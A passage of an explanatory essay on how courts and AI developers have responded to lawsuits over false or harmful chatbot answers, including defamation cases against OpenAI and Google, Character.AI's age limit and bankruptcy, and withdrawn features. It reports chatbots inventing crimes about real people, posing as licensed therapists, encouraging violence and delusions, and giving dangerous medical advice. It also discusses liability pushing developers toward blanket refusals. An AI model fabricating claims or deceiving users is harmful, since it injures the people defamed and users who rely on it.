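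Another difference is that the manufacturers in these studies could usually raise their prices, as Lederle apparently did. A developer that offers free answers can't, so it is closer to DuPont, which supplied five cents' worth of plastic. The vaccine study suggests that paying for accurate answers might improve them more than protecting developers from lawsuits would, although nobody has tested this for AI.

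Finally, an AI developer can leave a market much more easily than a vaccine company can. A vaccine company that stops production must either give up its factory and trained staff or keep paying for them, and it may need years to return. An AI developer can switch off one feature in an afternoon and keep the model running. It may therefore withdraw a feature over a risk too small to close a vaccine plant. It can also restore the feature just as quickly if a better model or a favorable court ruling reduces the risk, so the withdrawal need not last as long as the shortage of new implants did.

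## What have courts decided about false or harmful AI answers?

Courts have ruled on only a handful of claims over false AI answers, mostly at an early stage. In a US civil case, the defendant often begins with a motion to dismiss. The judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim. If they would, the case moves to discovery, in which the two sides exchange documents and question witnesses. The defendant can then ask for summary judgment, a decision without a trial because the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. A plaintiff who survives a motion to dismiss hasn't proved anything yet, but the developer now has to pay for discovery and may prefer to settle.

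### Warnings and efforts to reduce errors

*Walters v. OpenAI*, the Georgia case in which ChatGPT's warnings helped OpenAI, reached summary judgment. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, had filed against Washington State's attorney general. ChatGPT accurately summarized the passages that Riehl pasted in. When he gave it a link instead, it replied that it couldn't open it. After repeated requests, it produced a summary anyway, in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, worked out within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

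Walters sued OpenAI in June 2023. The court denied OpenAI's motion to dismiss without explanation, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, but granted it summary judgment in May 2025. The law firm summary Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* lists three grounds:

- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. ChatGPT had told Riehl that it couldn't open the document, OpenAI warned users about errors in several places, and Riehl didn't believe the accusation.
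- Walters had not shown negligence, and as a public figure Walters also had to show actual malice. An expert for OpenAI testified that the company led the industry in reducing false output, and Walters offered no evidence to the contrary.
- Walters admitted to having suffered no harm. Georgia law also ruled out punitive damages because Walters had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

The ruling rewards both accuracy work and disclaimers. OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors helped its defense on the question of fault, and its warnings helped both there and on how a reader would understand the answer. But a disclaimer costs far less than a better model. The law professor Eric Goldman points out in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that if disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, lawsuits of this kind will fail. Defamation law would then give developers a reason to keep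 their warnings but little reason to make their answers more accurate.

One trial court's ruling about an unusually well-informed reader is weak support for that conclusion. Riehl already had a copy of the lawsuit and knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up. A homeowner who looks up a roofer usually knows much less. Disclaimers will also probably lose force as people come to trust AI systems and rely on them at work, according to Inforrm, a media law blog. If so, making a chatbot more reliable would also make it harder for its developer to argue that nobody would believe what it says.

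Walters also argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would sometimes produce falsehoods. The court replied that this would be strict liability, under which any developer operating a large language model would be liable for its every mistake, no matter how careful the developer was. In Shavell's terms, the court looked only at OpenAI's care and declined to put pressure on its activity level.

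The court had little evidence about care, though, because Walters never showed what a reasonable developer would have done. A better-prepared plaintiff could bring an expert to testify that some affordable check would have caught the error. Goldman expects such arguments to be expensive, since the two sides would have to dispute what the industry is and what its standards are. OpenAI largely sets those standards, so it would probably meet them, but smaller developers might not. This could give a small developer a reason to withdraw a feature that a large one would keep.

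Google has tried the same defense in *Keene v. Google*, a federal case in Illinois. James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, is suing over AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows above its search results. Some allegedly stated that Keene was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. In January 2026 Google argued that its disclaimers would keep ordinary users from taking the summaries as fact, as the legal news service Mealey's reported in *Google* (2026).

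Despite this argument, the judge let part of the case proceed in September, treating whether a disclaimer had appeared at all as disputed, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). A disclaimer that users have to hunt for may therefore help a defendant much less in court than the repeated warnings in Walters's case.

### A summary in Google's own words

German courts have long treated search engines as intermediaries that need to act only after someone notifies them of an obvious violation. On May 28, 2026, in case 26 O 869/26, the Munich Regional Court I refused to extend this protection to Google's AI Overviews. These summaries had linked two publishing companies to fraud. Among other things, they falsely stated that one company lured customers into "subscription traps" (Munich Regional Court I, 2026, translated). The court granted a preliminary injunction,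 a provisional order to stop.

PPC Land, a marketing news site, describes three reasons the court gave for treating the summaries as Google's own statements. First, the summaries had their own wording and structure, and opened by answering "Yes" to the user's query. Second, they contained claims that appeared in none of the linked sources. The first source listed was a law firm's article that didn't mention the publishers. Third, if Google weren't responsible, the publishers would have nobody to sue, because no website had made the false claims.

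Google argued that informed users know not to trust AI answers blindly and can check the links. The court answered that casual readers may take a self-contained statement at face value, and that a speaker is liable even if readers could have discovered the truth through research. It added that the summaries would be much less useful if users had to verify every link. This reasoning conflicts with the reasoning in Walters's case. But the court found that the summaries contained no hint of being unreliable, so it didn't have to decide whether a prominent warning inside the text would have helped.

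Under the order in LG München I (2026), Google faces a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each breach if it repeats the banned claims. The fine punishes disobedience and doesn't compensate the publishers. Google told the court that a revision of its system had already removed the texts, but the court still saw a risk of repetition because Google hadn't signed a binding promise to pay a penalty if they came back. The order also applies outside Germany.

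The publishers won only in part. They failed to prove that a claim about a debt collection agency was false, and the court considered the claim too mild to shift the burden of proof to Google. Another statement they complained about didn't appear in either summary. Google must pay 80% of the costs and the publishers the rest.

The judgment gives Google a strong reason to check its summaries. The court noted that Google could compare a summary with its cited sources without contacting anyone. The need to contact others was the main practical difficulty in earlier search engine cases. Even a crude check might have worked here, since the first source never named the publishers. But the court also gave Google a reason to withdraw the feature. It held that AI summaries, unlike links, are not essential for using the internet, so Google could regain its old protection by returning to a plain list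 of results. Disclaimers look less useful here than in Georgia.

The court left open whether Google has to check a summary before anyone complains. It didn't need to decide, because the publishers had complained on February 2 and a similar summary still appeared on February 10. If later courts require action only after a complaint, Google could wait for complaints and remove summaries one by one. A duty to check in advance would affect every summary.

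*German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports Google's response that it invests heavily in the quality of AI Overviews and that the vast majority of them provide accurate information. Security Management quotes a longer version of the statement, in which Google added that the summaries are designed to reflect information on the web. The summaries in the Munich case did not reflect that information. Google said in June that it would appeal, and the ruling was not yet final.

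Other German courts have taken similar positions on different legal grounds. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, describes a Hamburg ruling against a chatbot's invented claim and a ruling in Hamm based on unfair competition law. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which could settle the question nationwide. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted that a false AI Overview could make Google liable, but dismissed a surgeon's case because the summary was not false.

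### When the company already knows

In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the activist Starbuck's complaint lists 22 statements that Google's AI systems made between August and October 2025. They included invented accusations of sexual assault and a claim that Starbuck had pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg. Google hasn't argued that any of the statements is true. On July 24, 2026, a Delaware judge denied Google's motion to dismiss (Adams, 2026). The judge made no finding on the merits and stressed that a complaint in Delaware only has to describe a claim that could possibly succeed.

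Much of the argument concerned what Google knew. Starbuck alleges that he complained publicly in December 2023, and that a Google employee then contacted him, tried unsuccessfully to help, and resigned. Google's legal department received letters from Starbuck on July 31 and August 12, 2025, before any of the 22 statements. Adams had not seen these letters, but they might have identified the false claims to the people responsible for Google's output, who might then have done nothing. If Starbuck can prove this, it would be evidence of actual malice.

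Google relied on the ruling against Walters. Adams noted that the Georgia court decided that case only after discovery, when it knew which warnings Riehl had seen. Walters also had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had reason to expect the false answer, whereas Starbuck alleges that Google received repeated warnings. Delaware law doesn't require proof that readers believed the statement, so half of the reasoning that protected OpenAI doesn't apply there. Google can raise its disclaimers again later.

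Starbuck's weakest evidence is the AI's own output. Besides the supposed confession of bias, Google's system allegedly produced a statement that it had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe a system that, by Starbuck's own account, constantly produced falsehoods. Adams accepted the figure for now because the system could have kept track. The figure is probably another hallucination, since a language model can't normally access a count of its conversations with other people. To win, Starbuck will need clear and convincing evidence about the state of mind of particular people at Google.

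The decision rewards a company for acting on complaints, but the company can do that without making its system more accurate. Blocking the name "Robby Starbuck" would also stop the false statements, at much lower cost. A public figure must show that the developer knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, so the developer has a strong reason to respond to people who have complained and a much weaker one to improve answers about people who haven't.

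Keene's allegations suggest that a narrow correction may not be enough. Keene complained to Google in May 2025 and says the company privately apologized for an unknown error. According to the amended complaint of October 14, 2026, a summary in June 2026 again mentioned a life sentence, and one in September called Keene a former drug "kingpin", which Keene also disputes. If this is accurate, the system produced new errors about the same person more than a year after the first complaint. A developer in this position would have to improve how its system handles everything written about Keene or stop summarizing that material. Google had not responded to the amended complaint when Bot Mutiny reported on it.

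Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, is the real plaintiff most like the roofer. Google's AI Overviews allegedly stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. No such lawsuit existed. According to PPC Land, Google cited four sources, including the attorney general's press release about other solar companies, but none mentioned Wolf River. The company can name customers who it says cancelled contracts worth $388,000 after reading the summaries. One cancelled a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive explained that the claims were false.

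Google says it fixed the problem quickly, but a search in November 2025 still produced the claim about a lawsuit. Wolf River isn't generally considered a public figure, so it probably has to prove only negligence. It can argue that a reasonable company would have checked whether its sources mentioned Wolf River. A ruling on that point would give developers the clearest guidance so far on how much checking the law requires.

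No court has yet reported a ruling on whether Google's AI libeled Wolf River. Almost a year after Wolf River sued, the courts had decided only which court should hear the case. Google tried to move it to federal court, where judges have a reputation for dismissing cases more readily. It had 30 days to do so after learning how much money was at stake. Wolf River sent a letter claiming $24.7 million in losses in March 2025, but Google waited until June. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) explains that a federal judge therefore sent the case back to state court in January 2026.

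*Starbuck v. Meta* ended without a ruling on the claims. Meta's chatbot had falsely stated that Starbuck took part in the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol. The two sides settled in August 2025, and Meta took Starbuck on as an adviser on policing its AI, according to PPC Land. Such a settlement can encourage others to sue, but it gives developers no legal standard to meet.

### Claims of bodily harm

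Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, she alleged that Character.AI had programmed its chatbots to present themselves as a real person, a licensed psychotherapist and an adult lover. The companies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the Constitution protects a chatbot's output as free speech. In May 2025 the judge ruled that they had to face the lawsuit (Claims Journal, *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide*, 2025).

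The judge treated the app as a product in its design but not in what the chatbot said. The ruling therefore gives developers more reason to add safety features such as age checks than to improve accuracy, because they can add an age check without making any answer more truthful. A chatbot's claim to be a licensed psychotherapist is hard to classify under this distinction, because it is both a false statement and something the company could have designed the chatbot never to say.

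A higher court will probably never review the distinction in this case, because in January 2026 the two companies agreed in principle to settle the suit, along with similar suits by families in other states (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The filings contained no admission of liability. Character.AI had already barred minors from open-ended chats.

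Some newer lawsuits are more directly about false or dangerous advice. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in California over her death. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive, and that this amounted to practicing medicine without a license, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. No court has yet found that ChatGPT gave this advice or that it caused her death.

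The licensing argument could push developers toward refusing to answer. Under ordinary negligence law, OpenAI could defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care to make ChatGPT's medical answers accurate. But careful research doesn't usually excuse an unlicensed person for practicing medicine. If courts applied the same reasoning to chatbots, more checking wouldn't solve the legal problem. The safest response would be to decline any request for a personal treatment plan, which would deprive patients of good plans as well as dangerous ones.

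On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe the main charge as making unfounded safety claims about harmful products. The states also accuse the company of falsely presenting ChatGPT as generally trustworthy and reliable. Their examples of harm include dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions and poor tax advice. Florida filed a similar suit in June, so courts in nine states may consider many of the same claims at the same time.

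These too are only allegations. OpenAI could reduce its exposure to the charge of deception by making ChatGPT as reliable as its marketing allegedly claimed, or by claiming less. Claiming less, like hedging, would leave the answers unchanged. It may still help users, since people who know how often a system is wrong have a better reason to check important answers.

On the same day, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more private suits against OpenAI in San Francisco. The group had already filed about a dozen in California, and the courts are handling many of them together.

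### How much have companies paid?

Plaintiffs demand sums far larger than any known payment. The table lists the cases against developers for which a sum or an outcome is public.

| Case | Amount demanded | Known payment |
|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | No actual damages | None |
| Munich publishers v. Google | An order, not damages | 80% of costs |
| *Wolf River v. Google* | About $110 million to $210 million | None reported |
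| *Starbuck v. Google* | $15 million | None reported |
| *Keene v. Google* | $2.5 million or $250 million | None reported |
| *Starbuck v. Meta* | Settled | Not public |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Settled | Not public |

Keene's complaint gives both figures without explaining the difference. Wolf River's estimate is also hard to interpret because it is several hundred times the value of the cancelled contracts the company has documented.

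As of October 2025, no US court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. None of the later rulings described here awarded damages either. Lawsuits are also rare for products that answer questions from hundreds of millions of people. PPC Land counted at least six AI defamation suits in the United States over the two years to November 2025.

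Liability costs AI developers more than the public record shows, because they have a reason to settle the cases they might lose. Nina Brown, a media law professor at Syracuse University, told reporters to expect such settlements, since one verdict against a developer could prompt many other people to sue. Weak cases are therefore the most likely to produce rulings, as Walters's did, while payments in stronger cases stay confidential.

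Even a weak case costs money to defend. OpenAI defeated Walters's claim, and Walters admitted that he had lost nothing. Goldman counted at least six lawyers from three firms on OpenAI's side and suspected that at least two of them charged more than $2,000 an hour. At $2,000 an hour, a hypothetical 1,000 hours of work would have cost OpenAI $2 million.

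## Which AI features were withdrawn after legal claims, and which stayed?

A lawsuit can cost a developer millions even if it wins, so a developer may change its product long before any court rules. Several AI features have disappeared or shrunk after somebody complained about false or harmful answers. As in the roofer's case, timing alone doesn't prove that the complaint was the reason. Five questions help in judging each case:

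- What happened just before the change? A claim that arrived afterwards can't be the cause, unless the company saw it coming.
- What reason did the company give? Few companies will credit a lawsuit, since that could sound like an admission, so silence about one proves little.
- Who else was putting pressure on the company?
- How much did the company remove? It may have closed the feature to everyone, or only to some users or for some questions.
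- Did the feature come back, and did it then make fewer mistakes?

If a company treats people who sued the same as people who only complained, the lawsuits themselves probably made little difference.

### The names ChatGPT wouldn't produce

In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped responding whenever the name "David Mayer" came up. They soon found five more names with the same effect, according to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024). OpenAI had placed a filter between the model and the user that stopped any reply containing a listed name and ended the chat with an error message.

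Brian Hood's name was probably the first on the list, and its addition is the clearest response to a tort claim among the product changes described here. Hood, an Australian mayor, had exposed corporate misconduct, but ChatGPT falsely stated that he had gone to prison for bribery. He threatened to sue for defamation and gave OpenAI 28 days to act. In April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements, which settled the dispute. By the middle of that year, ChatGPT wouldn't discuss Hood at all.

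The other names are harder to explain. ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment scandal about the law professor Jonathan Turley, citing a Washington Post article that didn't exist. Turley wrote about this but never sued, and he said OpenAI had never contacted him. His name was blocked anyway, while Mark Walters's name was not, even though Walters was suing OpenAI at the time. So a lawsuit wasn't necessary for a block, or enough to cause one. Walters had never asked OpenAI for a correction, which may explain the difference.

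Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* suggests privacy law led to at least one of the blocks. Guido Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had written publicly about using European law to make OpenAI delete his data, and OpenAI may have responded by blocking his name. Nobody has publicly explained the blocks on David Faber or Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor who had made no complaint. OpenAI lifted the block on "David Mayer", saying one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, but it didn't answer Ars Technica's questions about the other names.

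The two publications disagree about how much this reveals. Techdirt objected that Ars Technica was only speculating about the reasons, and Ars Technica's reporter replied that the filter dated from Hood's settlement and that OpenAI had never disputed this. Both may be partly right, since OpenAI could easily have introduced the filter after one defamation claim and then found it a convenient response to other kinds of complaint.

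A name filter removes very little of what ChatGPT can do, but it blocks harmless uses too. Ars Technica points out that a teacher with a student called David Mayer couldn't have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. Outsiders could also exploit the filter. Riley Goodside, an engineer at the AI company Scale AI, hid the name in faint letters in a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped working when it read the picture. A website owner could probably have kept ChatGPT from reading a page by putting a blocked name on it.

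The filter also did not change the underlying model. It applied to ChatGPT but not to OpenAI's application programming interface (API), which other companies use to build the model into their own products. A business using the API might still have received the false story about Hood. According to Techdirt, blocking names may be the cheapest way to avoid nuisance legal threats, but it probably can't work for long.

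### Gemma and the senator

Google's Gemma models are small models that developers can build into their own products. In 2025, people could also try them in AI Studio, a Google website for developers. When a user there asked whether Senator Marsha Blackburn had been accused of rape, Gemma generated a false story about a state trooper and a 1987 election campaign, with links to error pages and unrelated articles. Blackburn wrote to Google's chief executive, calling the answer defamation. On October 31, 2025, Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio.

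Google's statement did not mention Senator Marsha Blackburn's letter. According to a TechCrunch article that her office reprinted in *ICYMI in TechCrunch* (2025), Google said that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions and that it had never intended Gemma as a consumer tool. This explanation is plausible, since small models tend to know fewer facts, but Google acted only after Blackburn complained.

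Starbuck had already brought a tort claim against Google over false accusations by its AI models, including Gemma. Blackburn had raised that lawsuit at a Senate hearing, where a Google vice president called hallucinations a known issue that the company was working hard to reduce. Google kept Gemma in AI Studio after Starbuck sued and removed it after Blackburn's letter, so political pressure looks like the more immediate cause. The letter also served as a warning that could help prove actual malice if Google repeated the story.

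Google kept Gemma available through its API, and developers could still run copies they had downloaded. The removal therefore ended one way the public had been using Gemma but did not change the model. Android Authority's *Google's AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) interpreted the move as a pause until Google had better safeguards, but this was not a promise from Google.

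In both this case and Hood's, the developer protected itself mainly where it gave answers directly to the public. With an API, another company chooses how to use the answers and may share the blame if one of them harms somebody. Liability could therefore push risky uses toward the developer's business customers without improving the answers or helping a roofer defamed by one of those customers.

### Corrections without a damages claim

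Two other companies cut back features after bad publicity, with no known claim for damages. One was Apple, whose iPhone software turned BBC notifications into a false headline in December 2024, saying that the suspect in a well-known murder case had shot himself. The BBC complained, and in January 2025 Apple suspended its summaries of notifications from news and entertainment apps, saying it was working on improvements.

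Apple brought the summaries back later in 2025 as an option, with a warning that summarizing might change a headline's meaning. Apple may also have made them more accurate, but outsiders can't tell without error rates from before and after the suspension.

In January 2026 Google stopped showing AI Overviews for certain health searches, shortly after the Guardian reported that some of these summaries were misleading, including ones about the normal range for liver blood tests. Google declined to comment on individual removals but said it worked to improve the feature. The Guardian found that slightly different wordings of the same question could still produce a summary, so Google had removed particular results rather than the whole topic.

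AI companies made both of these changes without being sued, so lawsuits are not the only reason they change their products. The changes also show that bad publicity can produce the same crude responses as a lawsuit, since warning labels and blocked searches are easy to add in either case.

### Character.AI's age limit

Character.AI lets people talk with chatbots that play fictional characters or real people. On October 29, 2025, it announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by November 25. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reported that the company would first limit minors to two hours of chat a day, then gradually lower the limit. Minors could still make videos and stories with the characters, and the company introduced age checks.

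The change would require about 10% of the company's 20 million users to leave the app, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The families had sued in the United States, but the change also applied in other countries. A page from Australia's eSafety Commissioner gives the same starting date.

Lawsuits had been accumulating for a year. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024, and families in Texas and other states followed. One of the Texas complaints alleged that a chatbot had told a 17-year-old that killing his parents could be a reasonable response to limits on screen time. But the company was under pressure from several other directions by the time it announced the age limit:

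- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, was investigating how chatbots from seven companies affected children.
- The Texas attorney general was investigating possible deceptive marketing, as PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* reported, and California had enacted a law on companion chatbots earlier in October.
- Journalists had found chatbots modeled on dead teenagers. Another, modeled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, kept flirting with a reporter who was posing as a child.

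Character.AI attributed its decision to ban minors to recent news reports and questions from regulators. Harrison Dupré, in *Character.AI, Accused of Driving Teens to Suicide, Says It Will Ban Minors*, pointed out that the announcement never mentioned the lawsuits and cited no internal safety research. The chief executive, Karandeep Anand, declined to discuss the lawsuits with reporters. In August, he had said that his six-year-old daughter loved the app and that its disclaimers were clear enough. Such a quick reversal without citing new research suggests outside pressure, but doesn't show whether it came from the lawsuits, regulators or the press.

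Some observers gave the company more credit. In Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*, Kathleen Farley of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, compared the age limit to the film industry's voluntary ratings. A plaintiffs' lawyer quoted in the same article welcomed the change and hoped it would prevent further cases. The company could have hoped for that too, whatever reasons it gave publicly.

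An earlier change shows why dates can mislead. Character.AI introduced measures to stop sexual conversations with minors on the day Garcia sued, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. A company can't usually design and test such measures in a day, so either it knew the lawsuit was coming or it had planned the measures for other reasons and chose that day to release them.

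The age limit didn't make any answer more truthful. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, told Nolan that it also left in place the design features that make users, including adults, emotionally dependent. In Shavell's terms, Character.AI had reduced its activity level for users below the age limit, the group the lawsuits had mostly concerned.

The age limit did not end Character.AI's legal trouble. Kentucky's attorney general sued the company in January 2026, the same week that news broke of its settlements with the families. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) reported that Kentucky was the first state to bring a case over harm from a chatbot. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (Calvert, 2026) lists Character.AI's two founders among the defendants likely to settle with the families.

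### Did lawsuits bankrupt Character.AI?

On October 12, 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a US procedure that lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganizes or sells itself. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Character.AI is probably the most obvious candidate for an AI product destroyed by liability.

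The company's accounts suggest a different main cause. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) describes a sworn declaration by the new chief executive, Colin Adams, which says the company took in $5.3 million in August 2026 and had an operating loss of about $8 million to $9 million. *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that it spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on employees from January through August. Together, those two items alone averaged about $9.5 million a month. Even with no legal bills, the company would have lost around $4 million in August, its best month for revenue.

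Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company described enormous legal costs in its filings but also acknowledged that the business was unsustainable even without them. Not all the legal trouble came from injured users. In 2025, Disney demanded that Character.AI stop using Disney's copyrighted characters.

Liability could still have hurt Character.AI indirectly, by cutting off the investment it depended on. The company was losing money every month, and the lawsuits and regulators scared investors away, according to Rijo. Koebler argues that other AI companies have similar costs but can raise new money or, like Google and Meta, draw on advertising profits. But the losses alone may have put investors off. Character.AI had reportedly been exploring a sale or new funding because of rising costs even before it announced the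 age limit.

Dependence on investors also complicates the earlier theory that a firm with few assets will ignore large risks. Character.AI had little to lose by that standard, yet it gave up about a tenth of its users. A startup that needs new investors every year or two may have to reduce its legal risks to attract them, even if plaintiffs could not collect full damages from it.

The chatbots have stayed available through the bankruptcy, and the winning bidder plans to keep them running. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the platform at a December 2026 auction with a bid of more than $32 million, and Disney won a $20 million license to some of the platform's intellectual property, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The sale still needs a judge's approval at a hearing on December 7 and 8, according to *Character.AI Sold for $32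 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026).

People with claims against the old company may fare worse. The company proposed in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) to sell its assets free of existing claims, as far as the law allows. If the judge agrees, people already harmed may have to seek payment from the sale proceeds rather than from the new owner. Only $24.7 million of the winning bid is in cash. Adding Disney's $20 million brings the total to $44.7 million, which is less than the company's debts of more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The new owner would still be liable for any harm it causes, so it has the usual reasons to be careful.

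### ChatGPT's teenage users and GPT-4o

OpenAI faced similar claims but kept open-ended chat for minors. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued the company over his death by suicide. The next month OpenAI introduced parental controls, which let parents link their account to a teenager's, restrict some features and set hours when the teenager can't use ChatGPT. In January 2026 it began estimating users' ages from how they use ChatGPT and applying extra restrictions to those who are probably minors.

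OpenAI presented these measures as protection for teenagers. It has denied that its product was responsible for Raine's death and said it was working with mental health professionals to strengthen its safeguards, as Nolan reported. Other pressures included the FTC's investigation, which also covered OpenAI and began within weeks of the lawsuit. The timing still makes it likely that the lawsuit at least sped up the parental controls.

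The company also updated ChatGPT in the fall of 2025 to respond better to users in psychological distress. Around the same time, it confirmed plans to let adults generate erotic content. Knowing users' ages can help a developer restrict a product for minors while loosening it for adults. None of these changes was meant to make factual answers more accurate.

In November 2025, several lawsuits blamed GPT-4o, an older model that many users found unusually warm, for encouraging delusions and suicide. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, but the timing alone doesn't show that the lawsuits caused the removal.

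But OpenAI had already removed GPT-4o once, in August 2025, when it released GPT-5 and before Raine's parents sued. It restored the model for paying users within days because so many of them complained. OpenAI said it later retired GPT-4o for good because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Developers routinely replace old models, and OpenAI had wanted to replace this one before the lawsuits began. The lawsuits may have made it less willing to give in to complaints a second time. Users could still ask newer models the same questions, so they lost a particular style of conversation more than access to answers.

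### Features that stayed

Google has kept AI Overviews running, although the feature has attracted more defamation disputes than most AI features, including those brought by Wolf River, Keene and the Munich publishers. In its known responses to these disputes, Google mostly fixed individual results, and false claims about Wolf River and Keene reportedly kept appearing afterwards. Google may have improved the system as a whole in the same period without announcing it. It made broader and more public changes in 2024, after users mocked AI Overviews for advising them to put glue on pizza, rather than because of a court case. Google then relied less on jokes and on posts by internet users, and stopped showing summaries for some kinds of search.

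ChatGPT also stayed available after its lawsuits. OpenAI fought Walters's suit until it won and, as far as outsiders could tell, neither blocked his name nor changed the product because of the suit. Its work on reducing errors helped it win, but much of that work also served customers, so OpenAI would have had reason to do it even if Walters had never sued. Meta kept its chatbot after settling with Starbuck.

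Google and OpenAI had a great deal to lose by withdrawing. AI Overviews appear above the results in Google's main product, search, and ChatGPT is OpenAI's main product. Wolf River's documented loss of $388,000 is tiny compared with the income from either product. If AI summaries are central to its search business, Google wouldn't give them up even to avoid paying the $210 million Wolf River demands.

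### Why a list of withdrawals would mislead

News reports concentrate on features that disappear, which can make withdrawal look like the normal response to a legal claim. Suppose 40 AI features attract legal claims in a year, and developers withdraw 4, improve 12 and leave 24 alone. They would have improved three times as many features as they withdrew, but a list of withdrawals would contain only those 4 cases, each shortly after a lawsuit.

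Even that one-in-ten rate would need to be compared with the rate for features that nobody had complained about. If developers also withdrew 10% of those, because they were unpopular or out of date, the lawsuits might have had no effect. GPT-4o shows that this is a realistic concern.

Repairs are also much harder to see than withdrawals. When a model makes fewer mistakes about small businesses, users aren't notified, and the developer seldom explains which complaint led to the change. A list of withdrawals therefore makes liability look worse for users than it is.

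Other omissions have the opposite effect, because some withdrawals go unnoticed. Few people ask ChatGPT about Brian Hood, so OpenAI's filter on his name drew little attention for more than a year, until users noticed that the more common name David Mayer was also blocked. A developer could also make its system decline certain questions, or never release a feature, without anyone reporting a withdrawal. The known cases are too few and too unusual to reliably estimate how often features are withdrawn or kept.

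### Mostly narrowing, seldom full exit

The table includes features that stayed as well as those that companies cut back.

| Feature | Pressure on the company | Reason the company gave | What it did | Did accuracy improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT on certain names, from 2023 | Hood's legal threat, other complaints, perhaps a privacy request | None, except that one block was a mistake | Blocked the names for consumers, kept the API open | No sign of it |
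| Apple's news summaries, January 2025 | BBC complaint, publicity | Working on improvements | Suspended them, then restored them with a warning | Unknown |
| ChatGPT for teenagers, from September 2025 | Lawsuits, FTC | Protecting teenagers | Added parental controls and age estimates | Not the aim |
| Gemma in AI Studio, October 2025 | Senator's letter, Starbuck's lawsuit | Not a consumer tool | Closed the website version, kept the API open | No sign of it |
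| Character.AI for minors, November 2025 | Lawsuits, regulators, press | News reports and regulators' questions | Ended open-ended chat for under-18s | Not the aim |
| Some health AI Overviews, January 2026 | Guardian investigation | None for individual removals | Stopped showing summaries for some searches | Unknown |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | Lawsuits | Few people still used it | Replaced it with newer models | Unknown |
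| AI Overviews as a whole | Lawsuits in the US and Germany | Most summaries are accurate | Kept the feature, removed disputed texts | Unclear, and some errors returned |
| ChatGPT on Mark Walters | Lawsuit | Denied liability | Kept answering | No known specific fix |

No company in the table gave up an entire product because of a legal claim. Companies usually narrowed the feature instead, closing it to some users or for some questions. Apple suspended a whole feature for months, but because of publicity rather than a legal claim, and then restored it. When companies made repairs, they usually dealt with one disputed text at a time, and none published error rates showing that a feature had become more accurate after a complaint.

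The companies mostly gave up things they could easily spare, and they kept the features central to their business. Blocking six names cost OpenAI almost nothing, and Gemma's website version was a tool for trying out the model. Even Character.AI's age limit doesn't seem to have reduced its income for long. Rijo reports that monthly advertising revenue rose from about $0.5 million in July 2025 to $2.5 million in August 2026, when subscription revenue had reached $2.8 million. DuPont similarly stopped selling plastic for implants but kept its main customers.

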